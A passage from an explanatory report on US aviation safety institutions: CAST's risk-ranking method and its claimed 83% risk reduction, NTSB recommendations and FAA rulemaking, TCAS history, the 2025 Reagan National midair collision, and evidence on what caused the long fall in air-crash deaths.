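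A second team considered whether airlines could pay for the remedies and introduce them in time, whether the remedies needed lengthy rulemaking, and whether the public would accept them. It combined the best with proposals from another team, which had produced 192 remedies for accidents during approach and landing. The two lists led to only 13 projects.

To rank projects, CAST gave each past accident a severity score and estimated how much of its risk each project would have removed. Its later charts show risk in "full planeload equivalents". This unit appears to work like IATA's fatality risk, so a crash that kills half the people aboard would count as 0.5. The 65 accidents from 2000 to 2022 add up to 13.9 planeloads. The table applies the method to three invented accidents.

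| Past accident | Severity | Project | Estimated chance of preventing it | Risk removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft hits a hill and everyone dies | 1.0 | Terrain alarm | 80% | 0.80 |
| Aircraft stalls and half the people die | 0.5 | Stall training | 60% | 0.30 |
| Aircraft overruns a runway and a tenth die | 0.1 | Better reports of runway conditions | 90% | 0.09 |

The accidents have a total severity of 1.6. The terrain alarm removes half of that, stall training 19% and the runway reports 6%. The runway project ranks last even though it is the most likely to prevent its accident, because that accident killed the fewest people. Together the projects remove 1.19, or 74% of the total.

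If s is the severity of an accident, e is the chance that a project would have prevented it, and u is the share of airlines that have adopted the project, then:

risk reduction = u × (s₁e₁ + s₂e₂ + …) ÷ (s₁ + s₂ + …)

The table's figures are for the case where every airline takes part (u = 1). If only half of them install the terrain alarm, its contribution falls from 50% to 25%. If two projects could each have prevented the same crash, that crash also can't be counted in full for both.

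This method keeps a group from spending its money on whichever hazard was recently in the news. CAST also weighed costs against benefits, estimating that its plan would cost government and industry $540 million over 13 years and cut the average cost of accidents from $90 a flight to $32, a saving of more than $670 million a year. But the value of e is a matter of judgement, and people who know how a crash happened can easily overestimate how well a remedy would have worked. The method also can't rank a hazard that has never caused an accident, because that hazard has no severity score. CAST's team on runway incursions therefore began to use incidents as well as accidents. By 2018, CAST had more than 100 safety measures, and the 22 most recent had come from ASIAS data.

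### The claim of an 83% reduction

CAST is best known for the claim that fatality risk in American commercial aviation fell by 83% in about a decade. The FAA dates the fall to 1998–2008. SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* instead reports it as a fall in the fatality rate by 2007. Matthews, writing at the end of 2007, put the fall at 73% and conceded that CAST had narrowly missed its 80% target.

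| Source | Reduction | Period | What fell | Explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AeroSafety World | 73% | To September 2007 | Risk of fatal accidents | CAST's projects |
| SKYbrary | 83% | By 2007 | Fatality rate | CAST's projects |
| FAA | 83% | 1998–2008 | Fatality risk | CAST, new aircraft, regulations and other activities |

The 73% figure, like the estimate worked through above, is how much risk CAST's analysts thought the projects would have removed from a set of past accidents. It does not measure how far the death rate fell. The charts beside it use accidents from 1987 to 2000, although the original baseline stopped at 1996.

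None of the three sources explains how the 83% was calculated. It could be an updated estimate, since 25 of CAST's 65 projects were still under way in October 2007, or a fall in the actual record. So few airliners crash in any one year that comparing 1998 alone with 2008 alone would mean very little, so the starting point was probably an average over several years, most likely 1987–1996. That period includes most of the crashes that led to CAST's creation. After such a bad run, the record would probably have improved somewhat even if CAST had done nothing.

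American flying became much safer in those years, and CAST was probably one of several causes. The FAA also credits new aircraft and regulations. Risk was falling elsewhere too, and the worldwide risk figures from MIT News roughly halved over a similar period. Separating CAST's contribution from the other causes requires independent tests.

Outsiders would struggle to repeat CAST's calculation because they can't see how many airlines adopted each measure. The FAA's *Commercial Aviation Safety Team Safety Enhancements* (2005) shielded that information from public disclosure, and the 2025 proposal covered whether an airline had adopted a measure, how fully, and with what results. Airlines may not be candid without this confidentiality, but it leaves the public relying on an estimate by CAST, which also chose the measures.

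CAST has also changed what it measures. Its first goal concerned the fatal accident rate, according to a later CAST presentation, and its second was to halve fatality risk between 2010 and 2025. An accident that kills one passenger out of 150 counts as much as one that kills everybody in the fatal accident rate, but adds very little to fatality risk, which depends on the share of people on board who die. The 2025 collision near Washington killed everyone on the airliner, so it added a full planeload to the second measure, about as much as the United States added in an average 20-month period between 2000 and 2022.

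### Safety management systems, and the danger of paperwork

CAST's measures are voluntary, but the FAA required every scheduled American airline to have a safety management system (SMS) by March 2018, with a named executive accountable for safety. An SMS is a set of policies and procedures that an airline uses to identify its own hazards, judge and reduce their risks, and check that the remedies work. All 70 airlines met the deadline.

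The FAA describes an airline whose aircraft struck its tail on the runway during take-off, probably because the passengers were badly distributed. Under its safety management system (SMS), the airline must examine every step of loading the aircraft to find the mistake. The airline then adds a visual check and a passenger count to the flight attendants' checklist. FAA inspectors assess whether the new process works, whereas a traditional inspector might only have asked whether the crew broke a rule.

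An airline can follow all these steps on paper and still miss the hazard. Suppose managers promise to halve the number of unstable approaches. They can improve training, or they can set the software to check for stability at 500 feet instead of 1,000. The second option is cheaper, and the number will fall even if nobody flies differently. Staff who spend their days closing overdue items in a database also have less time to watch how people work. Ellis and colleagues describe today's systems as labour-intensive, with findings passing through a series of teams and review boards. They add that airlines still tend to deal with problems after they occur.

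Little hard evidence shows how often paperwork replaces attention to hazards. AviatorDB's *A House of Cards at 30,000 Feet*, a data company's press release, cites a finding by the Department of Transportation's inspector general that FAA inspectors accepted flawed root-cause analyses from American Airlines 92% of the time. A root-cause analysis should establish why a problem happened, so an inspector who approves a flawed one can close the case without the cause being fixed. The figure covers only one airline and comes secondhand from a company with a product to sell, so it can't show how common the failure is.

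In January 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that it would adopt a single SMS for the whole agency, replacing the different safety metrics its offices had been using. Shared metrics might help one office notice what another already knows. But the FAA already had reports of dozens of serious close calls near Washington before the 2025 collision, so a lack of data was not the main obstacle to preventing it.

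## How findings become changes, and why many do not

An investigation makes flying safer only if somebody acts on its findings, and the NTSB can't compel anyone to do so. The board usually sends its aviation recommendations to the FAA, but it also sends some to airlines, manufacturers and sometimes the armed forces.

### The route from a recommendation to a rule

The NTSB issued numbered recommendations after the January 2025 collision near Washington. In one of them, A-26-31, it asked the FAA to require many more aircraft to carry equipment that shows pilots the traffic around them. Federal law gives the Secretary of Transportation 90 days to answer a recommendation in writing, with either a timetable for adopting it or reasons for refusing.

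If the FAA does agree, the next step depends on what has to change. The agency can rewrite its own charts and its instructions to controllers within days. If a type of aircraft or part is unsafe, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or replace it, and in an emergency it can do so without waiting for public comment. A fast directive can still leave the cause of a crash in place. Nine days after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash in 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to handle the fault but let the planes keep flying with the same software, and a second crash killed 157 people.

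Requiring new equipment across the whole industry normally takes a regulation. The FAA drafts a proposal, estimates its costs and benefits, publishes it and considers the comments. The White House reviews the most significant rules. The final rule gives operators time to comply, often several years. Congress can shorten the debate by passing a law that orders the FAA to write the rule, as it did after the Colgan crash.

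The NTSB grades the response to a recommendation at each stage. *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the board marks a reply unacceptable if the agency disagrees, offers an alternative that would not address the concern, or takes too long. A recommendation stays open until the recipient finishes the work or the board gives up on it.

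The board has long put its overall acceptance rate at around 80%. That is high for nonbinding advice, but the rate usually leaves out recommendations that are still open. Suppose the board makes 100 recommendations, and recipients adopt 60, reject 15 and are still discussing the other 25. The acceptance rate is 60 out of 75, or 80%, although only 60% of the recommendations have led to a change. The rate also counts a reworded manual the same as new equipment on every airliner.

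### The cost-benefit test

The NTSB can recommend whatever it thinks would prevent an accident. The FAA must also consider whether a major rule is worth its cost, as presidents since Reagan have required federal agencies to do. To compare a rule's safety benefits with its cost, the Department of Transportation assigns a dollar value to preventing one death, about $13.7 million in 2024.

In a hypothetical example, a warning device costs $50,000 to install on each of 5,000 aircraft, or $250 million in all. The FAA estimates a 40% chance that, without the device, a collision will kill 67 people during the device's lifetime, and that the device would prevent 60% of such collisions. The expected saving is 67 × 0.4 × 0.6, or about 16 lives, worth $220 million. This is less than the cost of installation, so the device fails the cost-benefit test.

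Now suppose a collision leads the FAA to raise its estimate of the chance of another from 40% to 60%. The expected saving rises to 24 lives, worth $330 million, and the same device passes. Nobody can measure the chance of such a rare event precisely, and a recent crash makes a high estimate much easier to defend. This helps explain why safety rules often follow deaths, even when the hazard was already known.

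The test can also reveal harm that an investigator might overlook. After an infant travelling on a parent's lap died in the 1989 crash of United Flight 232 at Sioux City, Iowa, the NTSB asked the FAA to require a separate restraint for every child under two. The FAA refused because it expected some families to drive rather than buy an extra ticket, and driving is so much more dangerous than flying that the rule could cause more deaths than it prevented. The NTSB has disputed this forecast, but the FAA was right to consider it.

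### Thirty-seven years to a collision alarm

On 30 June 1956 a TWA Super Constellation and a United DC-7 collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Controllers did not separate aircraft in that airspace, so the crews had to see and avoid each other. The disaster helped persuade Congress to create the FAA's predecessor in 1958, and it prompted airlines and officials to look for a device that would warn pilots of a collision.

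Engineers soon realised that such a device should measure time, not distance. If r is the distance between two aircraft and v is the speed at which it is shrinking, the time left is:

τ = r ÷ v

Two aircraft four nautical miles apart have 30 seconds before they meet if they are closing at 480 knots, and two minutes if they are closing at 120 knots. An alarm based on distance alone would treat both cases alike.

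Obtaining r and v in flight was much harder. Early designs tried to detect other aircraft without relying on equipment aboard them, and proved impractical. Designs from the late 1960s and early 1970s worked in staged encounters, but only if both aircraft carried matching equipment. The FAA and the airlines concluded that these designs would give too many false alarms near busy airports. In the mid-1970s, engineers turned to transponders, the radio units many aircraft already carried to answer signals from ground radar. A device on an airliner could send its own signals and time the transponders' replies, so it could detect aircraft that had a transponder but not the device.

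On 25 September 1978 a Pacific Southwest Airlines Boeing 727 hit a small Cessna over San Diego, and 144 people died. The airline crew had told controllers they could see the Cessna, then lost sight of it. A conflict alert went off at the approach control centre 19 seconds before the collision, but controllers believed the crew had the Cessna in view. The FAA then stepped up its work on collision avoidance, and in 1981 it chose the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). The full version, TCAS II, warns of nearby traffic and, if a collision still seems likely, tells one crew to climb and the other to descend.

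TCAS was still not compulsory on 31 August 1986, when an Aeroméxico DC-9 and a private Piper collided over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people. The Piper's transponder did not transmit its altitude, so TCAS could have warned the airline crew that another aircraft was nearby but not told them which way to go. The FAA therefore required transponders that report altitude around major airports. At the end of 1987 Congress required airliners with more than 30 seats to carry TCAS II by the end of 1991, and it later allowed the FAA to extend the deadline to the end of 1993.

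| Period | What happened | Main cause of delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1956 to mid-1970s | Designs didn't work, needed matching units or gave too many false alarms | Technology |
| Mid-1970s to 1981 | Engineers had a promising approach, and the FAA was still choosing a design | Technology and institutions |
| 1981–1987 | Testing continued, but airlines had no duty to buy the system | Technology and institutions |
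| 1987–1993 | Airlines installed the system under a legal deadline | Production and installation |

Technological limits explain roughly the first 20 of the 37 years. An earlier mandate might have forced airlines to install a device that pilots learned to ignore. The next 12 years are harder to excuse, although necessary tests took up some of that time.

The technology for the next improvement is much further along. ADS-B Out broadcasts an aircraft's satellite-derived position, and the FAA has required it in busy airspace since 2020. ADS-B In, which receives those broadcasts and shows pilots the surrounding traffic, is still optional. AVweb's *Moran, Cruz Urge House Action on ROTOR Act* reports Senator Ted Cruz's statement that the NTSB has repeatedly called over the past two decades for aircraft to both send and receive these broadcasts. Portable receivers already exist, so this delay is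 mostly institutional. By contrast, the technical standard for ACAS Xr, a newer collision avoidance system for helicopters, was unfinished when the NTSB reported in January 2026 on the Washington collision.

### The warnings at Reagan National

Helicopters near Reagan National follow routes printed on a special chart. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) traces that chart to one of the board's own recommendations, made after a helicopter and a Boeing 727 came into conflict while taking off from the airport. The FAA published the chart in 1986 and made no significant change to the routes before the collision. FAA rules required a review every year, but the agency could not produce records of any reviews. FAA officials testified that the routes were not designed to keep helicopters and airliners apart. The charts that airline pilots used did not show the helicopter routes.

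In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet came within 200 feet of each other near Reagan National Airport, and the jet had to abandon its landing, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. A working group of controllers formally proposed moving part of Route 4, which ran along the Potomac's east bank, away from the approach to runway 33. One member recalled hearing that the FAA could not remove the route because of "continuity of government operations or security". The NTSB found no written record of the request or any reply, although members said they had raised the idea again later.

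In 2022 the group made a more modest request. It asked for three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart to warn pilots about places with a higher collision risk, including the point where Route 4 met the approach to runway 33. The FAA's chart office declined because hotspots were for hazards on the ground and did not fit the specification for that type of chart. It did accept the group's changes to helicopter zone boundaries, which had begun as a response to noise complaints.

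The FAA's data also showed the danger. NTSB investigators examined 944,179 commercial arrivals and departures between October 2021 and December 2024. On 15,214 occasions, or about 13 a day, an airliner and a helicopter were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. Many of these were probably routine, since the route took helicopters past the airport. But in 85 cases, about two a month, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. AVweb's *NTSB Issues ‘Urgent’ Call to Prohibit DCA Helo Traffic* adds that, on average, a crew received a TCAS instruction to manoeuvre away from a helicopter about once a month.

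None of those 85 encounters ended in a crash, which may have made the arrangement look safer than it was. Controllers routinely let helicopter pilots keep clear of airliners by sight. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy (2026) told Congress that because the practice had worked so often, controllers could find it harder to notice when it was failing.

### 29 January 2025

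An Army Black Hawk on a night training flight was heading south along Route 4. American Airlines Flight 5342, from Wichita, was approaching the airport with 64 people aboard. The controller asked its crew to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1, which took the jet across the helicopter's path. Helicopters on Route 4 could fly as high as 200 feet there, which in places left only 75 feet between them and the descent path to runway 33.

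One controller was handling both helicopters and airliners, although the tower had enough staff to divide the work. About 90 seconds before the collision, he was responsible for 12 aircraft. He had already told the helicopter crew that a jet was circling to runway 33, but they did not receive the word "circling". The instructor pilot said he could see the jet and asked to keep clear of it visually. The jet was one of five aircraft approaching from the south in the dark, so the instructor may have been looking at another one.

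A conflict alert sounded in the tower a little over 20 seconds before the collision. The controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet, then told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch at that moment, which blocked the instruction. The instructor again said he had the jet in sight. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet, killing all 67 people aboard. As in the San Diego collision 46 years earlier, the controller had relied on a crew's statement that they could see the other aircraft, and the alert came too late to help.

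The jet carried TCAS, but the system doesn't tell pilots to climb or descend when they are close to the ground, so the crew got only a traffic warning, 19 seconds before impact. Homendy told Shepardson that the NTSB's simulations indicated ADS-B In could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before. In other simulations, a newer collision avoidance system that gave instructions at lower altitudes cut the risk of this collision by more than 90%.

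NTSB investigators found the helicopter's transponder switched on but wrongly configured. The helicopter had transmitted no ADS-B data for at least two years. Press accounts often say instead that it was not broadcasting its position for security reasons, and the Army did have permission to fly some missions that way. Broadcasting would not have helped the jet's crew that night, because they had no ADS-B In to receive the signal.

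In January 2026 the board adopted its report, with 74 findings (75 in a later NTSB statement) and 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. The board's statement of probable cause begins with the FAA's decisions about the route and the agency's failure to review its data and act on earlier recommendations. It also cites the helicopter crew's failure to stay clear, the controllers' workload, and the Army's failure to teach its pilots how far their altimeters could be wrong. Homendy said that no one had listened for years, according to KTVZ.

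### What the FAA changed, and what it left to Congress

The FAA moved quickly where it could change its own operations. On 11 March 2025 the NTSB urged it to close part of Route 4 whenever aircraft were landing on runway 33 or taking off in the opposite direction. Three days later the FAA removed that section from the chart, and the board rated the response as exceeding its recommendation. After 2013, controllers had asked the FAA to move the same section.

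The FAA also suspended Army training flights near the airport in May 2025, after a Black Hawk came so close that two passenger jets had to abandon their landings, according to CBS News' *Army wants to resume training flights* (2026). UA.News reports that the FAA cut arrivals from 36 an hour to 26, then raised them to 30 in January 2026. In May 2026 the agency said it had stopped relying on pilots' eyesight to separate helicopters from airliners near congested airports.

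The FAA did much less about equipment. In July its administrator, Bryan Bedford, told Reuters that the agency could move forward on ADS-B without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers. By September it had not said whether it would write a rule requiring ADS-B In. The NTSB judged 11 of the FAA's 33 replies unacceptable, including the one on ADS-B In. The FAA pointed to a directive to keep planes and helicopters apart and to its reviews of helicopter routes, which were finished in four cities and under way in six more.

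Congress had two competing bills. The Senate's ROTOR Act ordered the FAA to require ADS-B In by 31 December 2031 on aircraft that already had to carry ADS-B Out, and it narrowed the military's exemptions from broadcasting. The House's ALERT Act covered more of the NTSB's recommendations, but its original version left much of the equipment rule to negotiation with industry and allowed alternatives. AVweb's *Pilot Union, NTSB Chair Push Back on House ALERT Act* (2026) reports that the NTSB's chair and the airline pilots' union objected to the House bill.

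The Senate passed the ROTOR Act unanimously in December 2025. Some House members worried about the cost, and Sam Graves, chair of the transportation committee, wanted to spare private aircraft. Just before the House voted in February 2026, the Pentagon withdrew its support, citing budgetary burdens and security risks, according to Fox 5 DC's *What is the ROTOR Act?*. The House voted 264 to 133 in favor, one vote short of the two-thirds majority that the fast-track procedure required.

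On 26 February, Homendy and Graham (2026) and the NTSB's other leaders told the House in a letter that they could not support the ALERT Act as introduced because it did not fully respond to the board's recommendations. House leaders then revised the bill, and in March the NTSB's *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026) said that the new version would address the recommendations once implemented. The House passed it in April by 396 votes to 10, and the two chambers spent the summer trying to reconcile their bills.

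In October the Army released its own investigation, which found "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management", according to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026). On 17 November senators announced an agreement in principle to require ADS-B In on civilian aircraft, but they had not published the text, as AviationPros' *Lawmakers Advance Aviation Safety Legislation, Amid FAA Funding Debacle* noted. They had also not agreed on rules for the military, which matters because a receiver is much less useful if nearby aircraft don't broadcast.

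Neither bill had become law at the start of December. AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA* reports that the Army had planned to resume training flights that month, but postponed them after objections from lawmakers and the NTSB and was aiming for January. The FAA said it had not received a formal request and would conduct a safety review if one arrived.

### Should the investigator be able to give orders?

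One reason to give investigators only advisory powers is to keep them independent, since an investigator that wrote rules would have to judge its own rules after a crash. It would also have to defend them in court and estimate their costs, and it might start recommending only what it could get through that process. Investigators can also be wrong, as the long search for the cause of the 737 rudder crashes showed, and the child-seat case shows how a sensible recommendation might do harm elsewhere. Somebody has to weigh 50 new demands against the other hazards that compete for the same money and staff.

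But the FAA runs the air traffic system, which makes it a poor judge of NTSB recommendations about controllers or routes, because it is partly ruling on its own conduct. The cost of new equipment also falls on airlines, aircraft owners and the armed forces, who know what they will have to pay and can lobby against it, while the passengers who would die without the equipment don't know who they are.

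Congress can overrule the FAA, but it has been an unreliable substitute. Its deadline for TCAS proved too short, and it imposed a 1,500-hour rule that the NTSB had never requested. In 2024 it allowed more flights at Reagan National, and the NTSB later listed growing traffic there as a contributing factor in the collision. The National Academies' committee has since advised Congress to require a public assessment of the airport's safety and capacity before adding more flights.

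If the NTSB had had the power to write rules, airliners would probably have got ADS-B In sooner. That power would not necessarily have moved Route 4, because the proposal to move it came from the FAA's own controllers. The FAA already has a duty to reply to NTSB recommendations, but it could drop the controllers' warning without replying. Requiring a named official to answer the controllers in writing by a fixed date would have been a smaller reform than letting the NTSB write rules, and the FAA would have had to either move the route or record its reasons for keeping it.

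## How much of the fall in deaths the system can be credited with

Flying became about 39 times safer over half a century in which accident investigation, incident reporting and regulation all improved, but so did engines, simulators, crew training and navigation. Nobody ran the experiment that would have separated their effects most clearly, which was to give randomly chosen countries an independent investigator or a confidential reporting system and leave the others without one.

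Arnold Barnett's research focuses more on measuring the fall in risk than on explaining it. According to MIT News, he suggests the fall came from a combination of technology such as collision avoidance systems, extensive training, and the work of organisations such as the FAA and the NTSB. That is probably right, but this doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Everything changed at once

Between 1974 and 1976 the United States moved the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation, opened ASRS, and required airliners to carry a terrain alarm. If flying became safer in the following decade, any of these changes or newer jets could have been responsible.

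The accident rates of individual airlines show how little can be concluded from the timing. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) lists rates for 11 large American airlines that flew throughout 1957 to 1986. The table gives the median airline's rate, calculated from that list, and the rates of two airlines that improved at different times.

| Period | Median of 11 airlines | American | Delta |
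| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1957–60 | 13.2 accidents per million departures | 24.8 | 10.9 |
| 1966–70 | 9.0 | 7.7 | 11.2 |
| 1971–75 | 7.5 | 9.1 | 11.6 |
| 1981–86 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 1.6 |

The median fell by 43% before ASRS existed, so accident rates could improve a great deal without confidential reporting. It then fell by another 52% in less time. The new institutions may have helped, but so may the new alarm. American made most of its progress before 1971 and Delta made all of its after 1975, although both had the same regulator and investigators. The Civil Aeronautics Board was already investigating crashes during the earlier decline, so that decline isn't evidence against investigation.

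Some of the other changes that reduced deaths, such as better crew training, came partly from accident investigations. In December 1978 a United DC-8 ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain was preoccupied with a landing gear problem, and ten people died. The NTSB urged better training in how captains use their crews and how junior crew members speak up. Airlines went on to develop this training, now called crew resource management. The investigation therefore deserves part of the credit for the lives the training saved.

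Fatal accidents are now so rare that an experiment to test a safety reform would take many years, even if the world's airlines agreed to it. IATA's average for 2021–2025 was one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights. If half the world's airlines adopted a reform that halved their rate, researchers would need about 46 fatal accidents among the other airlines and 23 among the reformers to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the effect from luck by the usual statistical standards. That would take about 258 million flights in each group, and at the 2025 level of worldwide flying the two groups together would need more than 13 years to complete them.

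### The alarm that tells pilots to pull up

The best-documented case is the crash in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground. An engineer quoted in Honeywell's *Don Bateman's Brainchild Still Saving Lives After 50 Years* says such crashes were the leading cause of fatal aircraft accidents in the United States in the late 1960s. Don Bateman, an engineer at a company that later became part of Honeywell, conceived the ground proximity warning system in response.

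In the early 1970s, researchers reviewed such crashes and found that this kind of alarm could have prevented many of them. The NTSB recommended it, and the FAA made it compulsory for large airliners in 1974. TWA Flight 514, which hit Mount Weather that December, didn't have the alarm. AOPA describes the crash as the latest in a long string of similar ones.

The original system relied on the radio altimeter, which bounces a signal off the ground directly below the aircraft. The time left before impact is the distance to the ground divided by the speed at which it is shrinking, as with the distance between two aircraft on a collision course.

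Suppose an aircraft is flying level at 240 knots, about 400 feet a second, 1,000 feet above the ground. If the ground rises one foot for every ten feet the aircraft travels, the gap shrinks by 40 feet a second and the crew has 25 seconds before impact. If it rises one foot for every two, the gap shrinks by 200 feet a second and the crew has five seconds. NBAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems* calls the system's inability to detect a steep mountain ahead its "blind spot". Air & Space's *Ground Proximity Warnings*, written long after the American rule, put worldwide losses at about four flights a year.

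One of those losses was American Airlines Flight 965, which hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995, killing 159 people. The alarm sounded about 12 seconds before impact. The crew tried to climb, but they had not retracted the speedbrakes, which are wing panels that slow an aircraft down. By then Bateman's team was working on an enhanced system that compared the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map, so it could warn of mountains ahead. It came into service in 1996 or 1997. The NTSB asked the FAA to study it and, if it worked, to require it. In 2000 the FAA issued a rule requiring it, which gave operators of existing aircraft until 2005 to install it.

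Aviation Today's *Terrain Avoidance Technology* (2006) reported that such crashes then appeared to have dropped to virtually zero among the American aircraft covered by the rules. One still occurred in 2013, when a UPS cargo jet came down short of the runway at Birmingham, Alabama, killing both pilots. Uniting Aviation's *Aviation Safety* says that almost 99% of flights worldwide now have some form of terrain warning, and that the rate of these accidents is a seventh of what it was in 1998.

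This is good evidence that the alarm works, but not that it caused the whole sevenfold fall. A passenger's overall risk of dying fell about fivefold between 1998–2007 and 2018–2022, so crashes into terrain would probably have become less common anyway. Satellite navigation, for example, has made crews less likely to get lost. A more direct measure is the number of times the alarm saved an aircraft. Honeywell documented 20 cases in the enhanced system's first five years in which the system had saved an airliner from certain disaster, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit organisation. Honeywell sells the system, so it had a reason to overstate the number, but even half as many would mean two major crashes prevented a year.

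The alarm's effectiveness also depends on how pilots respond to it. IATA found that pilots had not responded adequately to a terrain warning in 47% of the 51 accidents and incidents it examined. Training can improve their responses, and so can reducing false alarms, as ASIAS set out to do.

Did technology or institutional learning stop these crashes? In an invented example, 100 aircraft will hit terrain if nothing changes, and the alarm prevents 80% of the crashes on flights that have it. Without a rule requiring the alarm, a quarter of flights have it.

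| Alarm exists? | Rule requires it? | Flights that carry it | Crashes prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | None | 0 |
| No | Yes | None | 0 |
| Yes | No | 25% | 20 |
| Yes | Yes | 100% | 80 |

All 80 of those aircraft would have crashed without the inventor, and 60 of them would have crashed without the regulator. If each takes credit for every crash that would have happened without them, their claims add up to 140 crashes, but they prevented only 80. Any split of the 80 between technology and institutions depends on an arbitrary decision about who gets credit for the 60 crashes that took both to prevent.

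The same difficulty affects CAST's estimate of how much risk its projects removed. *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)* (Potter, 2006), an FAA report to CAST, calls the enhanced alarm "a stunning success". CAST had good reason to promote the alarm, but the device came from a manufacturer and used the American military's satellites.

Investigators deserve less credit for spotting this hazard than for some others, because an airliner crashing into a mountain is obvious without an investigation. They showed that the aircraft had been working and the crew hadn't known they were about to hit the ground, so a warning might have saved them. These findings also gave the FAA a reason to make every airline buy a warning system. Bateman might have invented the alarm without the investigators, but airlines would probably have taken longer to install it.

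### Rich countries, poor countries and private pilots

In 2018–2022 the risk of death per boarding in Barnett's third tier of countries was 36.5 times that in the top tier. The third-tier risk works out at about one death per 2.2 million boardings, somewhat worse than the world average for 1998–2007. The third tier had about a seventh of the world's boardings in 2018–2022 but around 85% of the deaths, calculated from Barnett's figures.

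Airlines in these countries can buy the same Boeing and Airbus models as everyone else, so the gap suggests that good aircraft are not enough. But it can't show that investigation and reporting make the difference, because poorer countries also tend to have older aircraft, fewer radars, worse runways and less money for training. A government that can afford a competent investigator can usually afford better equipment, runways and training too.

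The gap is also harder to interpret because Barnett and Reig Torra sorted countries by safety record, so the top tier was bound to look safer than the bottom one. Luck alone is unlikely to explain a 36-fold difference, but grouping countries by their safety results can't show what caused those results. A fairer test would sort countries by whether they had an independent investigator and then compare death rates.

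The second tier was as safe as the top tier in those years, even though it includes India, where the investigation bureau and the regulator belong to the same ministry. This is some evidence against the view that independence is essential. But five years is a short period, and one more crash like Air India 171 would have more than doubled the two tiers' combined deaths.

In the United States, the NTSB investigates both private and airline crashes, and private pilots can report to ASRS and qualify for the same limited immunity as airline pilots. Yet general aviation, which includes private flying and activities such as flight training, remains far more dangerous than airline flying. *Assessing economic performance and aviation accidents* (Pérez-Granja, Pérez-Sánchez and Pérez-Rodríguez, 2024) cites estimates from 2013 that general aviation's accident rate is about 50 times that of commercial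 aviation and its fatality rate about 53 times. Daleo reports 321 deaths across American civil aviation in 2024, a year with no major airline crash.

This shows that investigation and confidential reporting are not enough to make flying as safe as it is on an airline. An airline flight has two professional pilots who train regularly in simulators, maintenance staff, and legally required collision and terrain alarms. A private pilot may fly alone in an old single-engine aircraft to a small airfield with no control tower.

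The comparison doesn't show that the system is useless, however. Private flying might be even more dangerous without it, and deaths across American civil aviation fell by a third between 2010 and 2024. Private pilots also get a weaker version of the system. Few private crashes get the long investigation and public vote that follow an airline disaster, and there is often no company to carry out the NTSB's recommendations. An airline can change a checklist for thousands of pilots at once, whereas owners of small aircraft each have to hear about the lesson, believe it applies to them and pay for any new equipment.

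### What the studies of airlines found

Statistical studies can get closer to an answer by testing whether airlines have fewer accidents after events they could learn from. Haunschild and Sullivan followed 310 American airlines from 1983 to 1997 to find out whether airlines learn more from events with varied causes or similar causes.

One airline executive they interviewed gave an example of why variety might help. A pilot at his company took off without having the ice removed from the aircraft, which caused an accident. Within a year, a maintenance crew forgot to replace covers on two engines, which then lost their oil in flight. The two events seemed unrelated, but when the airline looked for a link, it found that its pressure for on-time departures had led both the pilot and the mechanics to hurry. If two pilots had made the same mistake, the airline might simply have blamed the pilots.

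Haunschild and Sullivan sorted the causes in NTSB records into 23 categories and measured their variety with the formula:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Each p is the share of the causes that fall into one category. An accident with a single cause scores zero. One with two mechanical faults and one pilot error scores 0.64, and one with a mechanical fault, a pilot error and a maintenance error scores 1.10, because its causes are more evenly spread. The study averaged or added up each airline's scores over the previous three years, giving more weight to recent events, and compared the results with the airline's accidents and incidents in the following year. It controlled for the airline's size, age and profitability, the number and severity of its earlier events, and the industry's accumulated experience.

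Airlines averaged 4.07 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures. A one-standard-deviation increase in the variety of causes within each event was associated with a rate 0.88 lower the following year, a fall of about a fifth. The same increase in variety across an airline's different events was associated with a rate 1.66 lower, a fall of about two-fifths. Airlines with more varied experience also later had fewer pilot errors.

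These are large effects, but they didn't apply to the airlines that carry most passengers.

| Type of airline | Airlines | Accidents and incidents | Rate per 100,000 departures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large majors | 12 | 531 | 1.18 |
| Nationals | 34 | 220 | 2.48 |
| Large regionals | 90 | 224 | 5.99 |
| Medium regionals | 174 | 371 | 8.78 |

The 12 largest airlines were the only group that did not benefit from varied causes. They improved as the whole industry gained experience. This could be because they learned from other airlines' accidents or because better technology and regulation reached them first. The medium regional airlines had only about two events each in 15 years. If one of them had a single incident in a year with 1,000 departures, its rate would be 100 per 100,000 departures, and it would almost certainly look safer the next year even if it had learned nothing. Haunschild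 and Sullivan's controls reduce this problem but may not remove it.

They also found that having had more events with a particular cause did not make an airline less likely to have that cause again, except for events with a single cause. This is awkward for the principle that nobody should die for the same reason twice. They suggest that repeated, similar errors don't push an airline to look for underlying causes.

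The study also can't show what would have happened without the NTSB, because the board kept records on every airline in the sample and supplied the data on causes. A thorough investigator may find five causes where a hurried one finds two, so "varied causes" may partly measure the quality of the investigation. That would support the value of investigation, but the study wasn't designed to test it.

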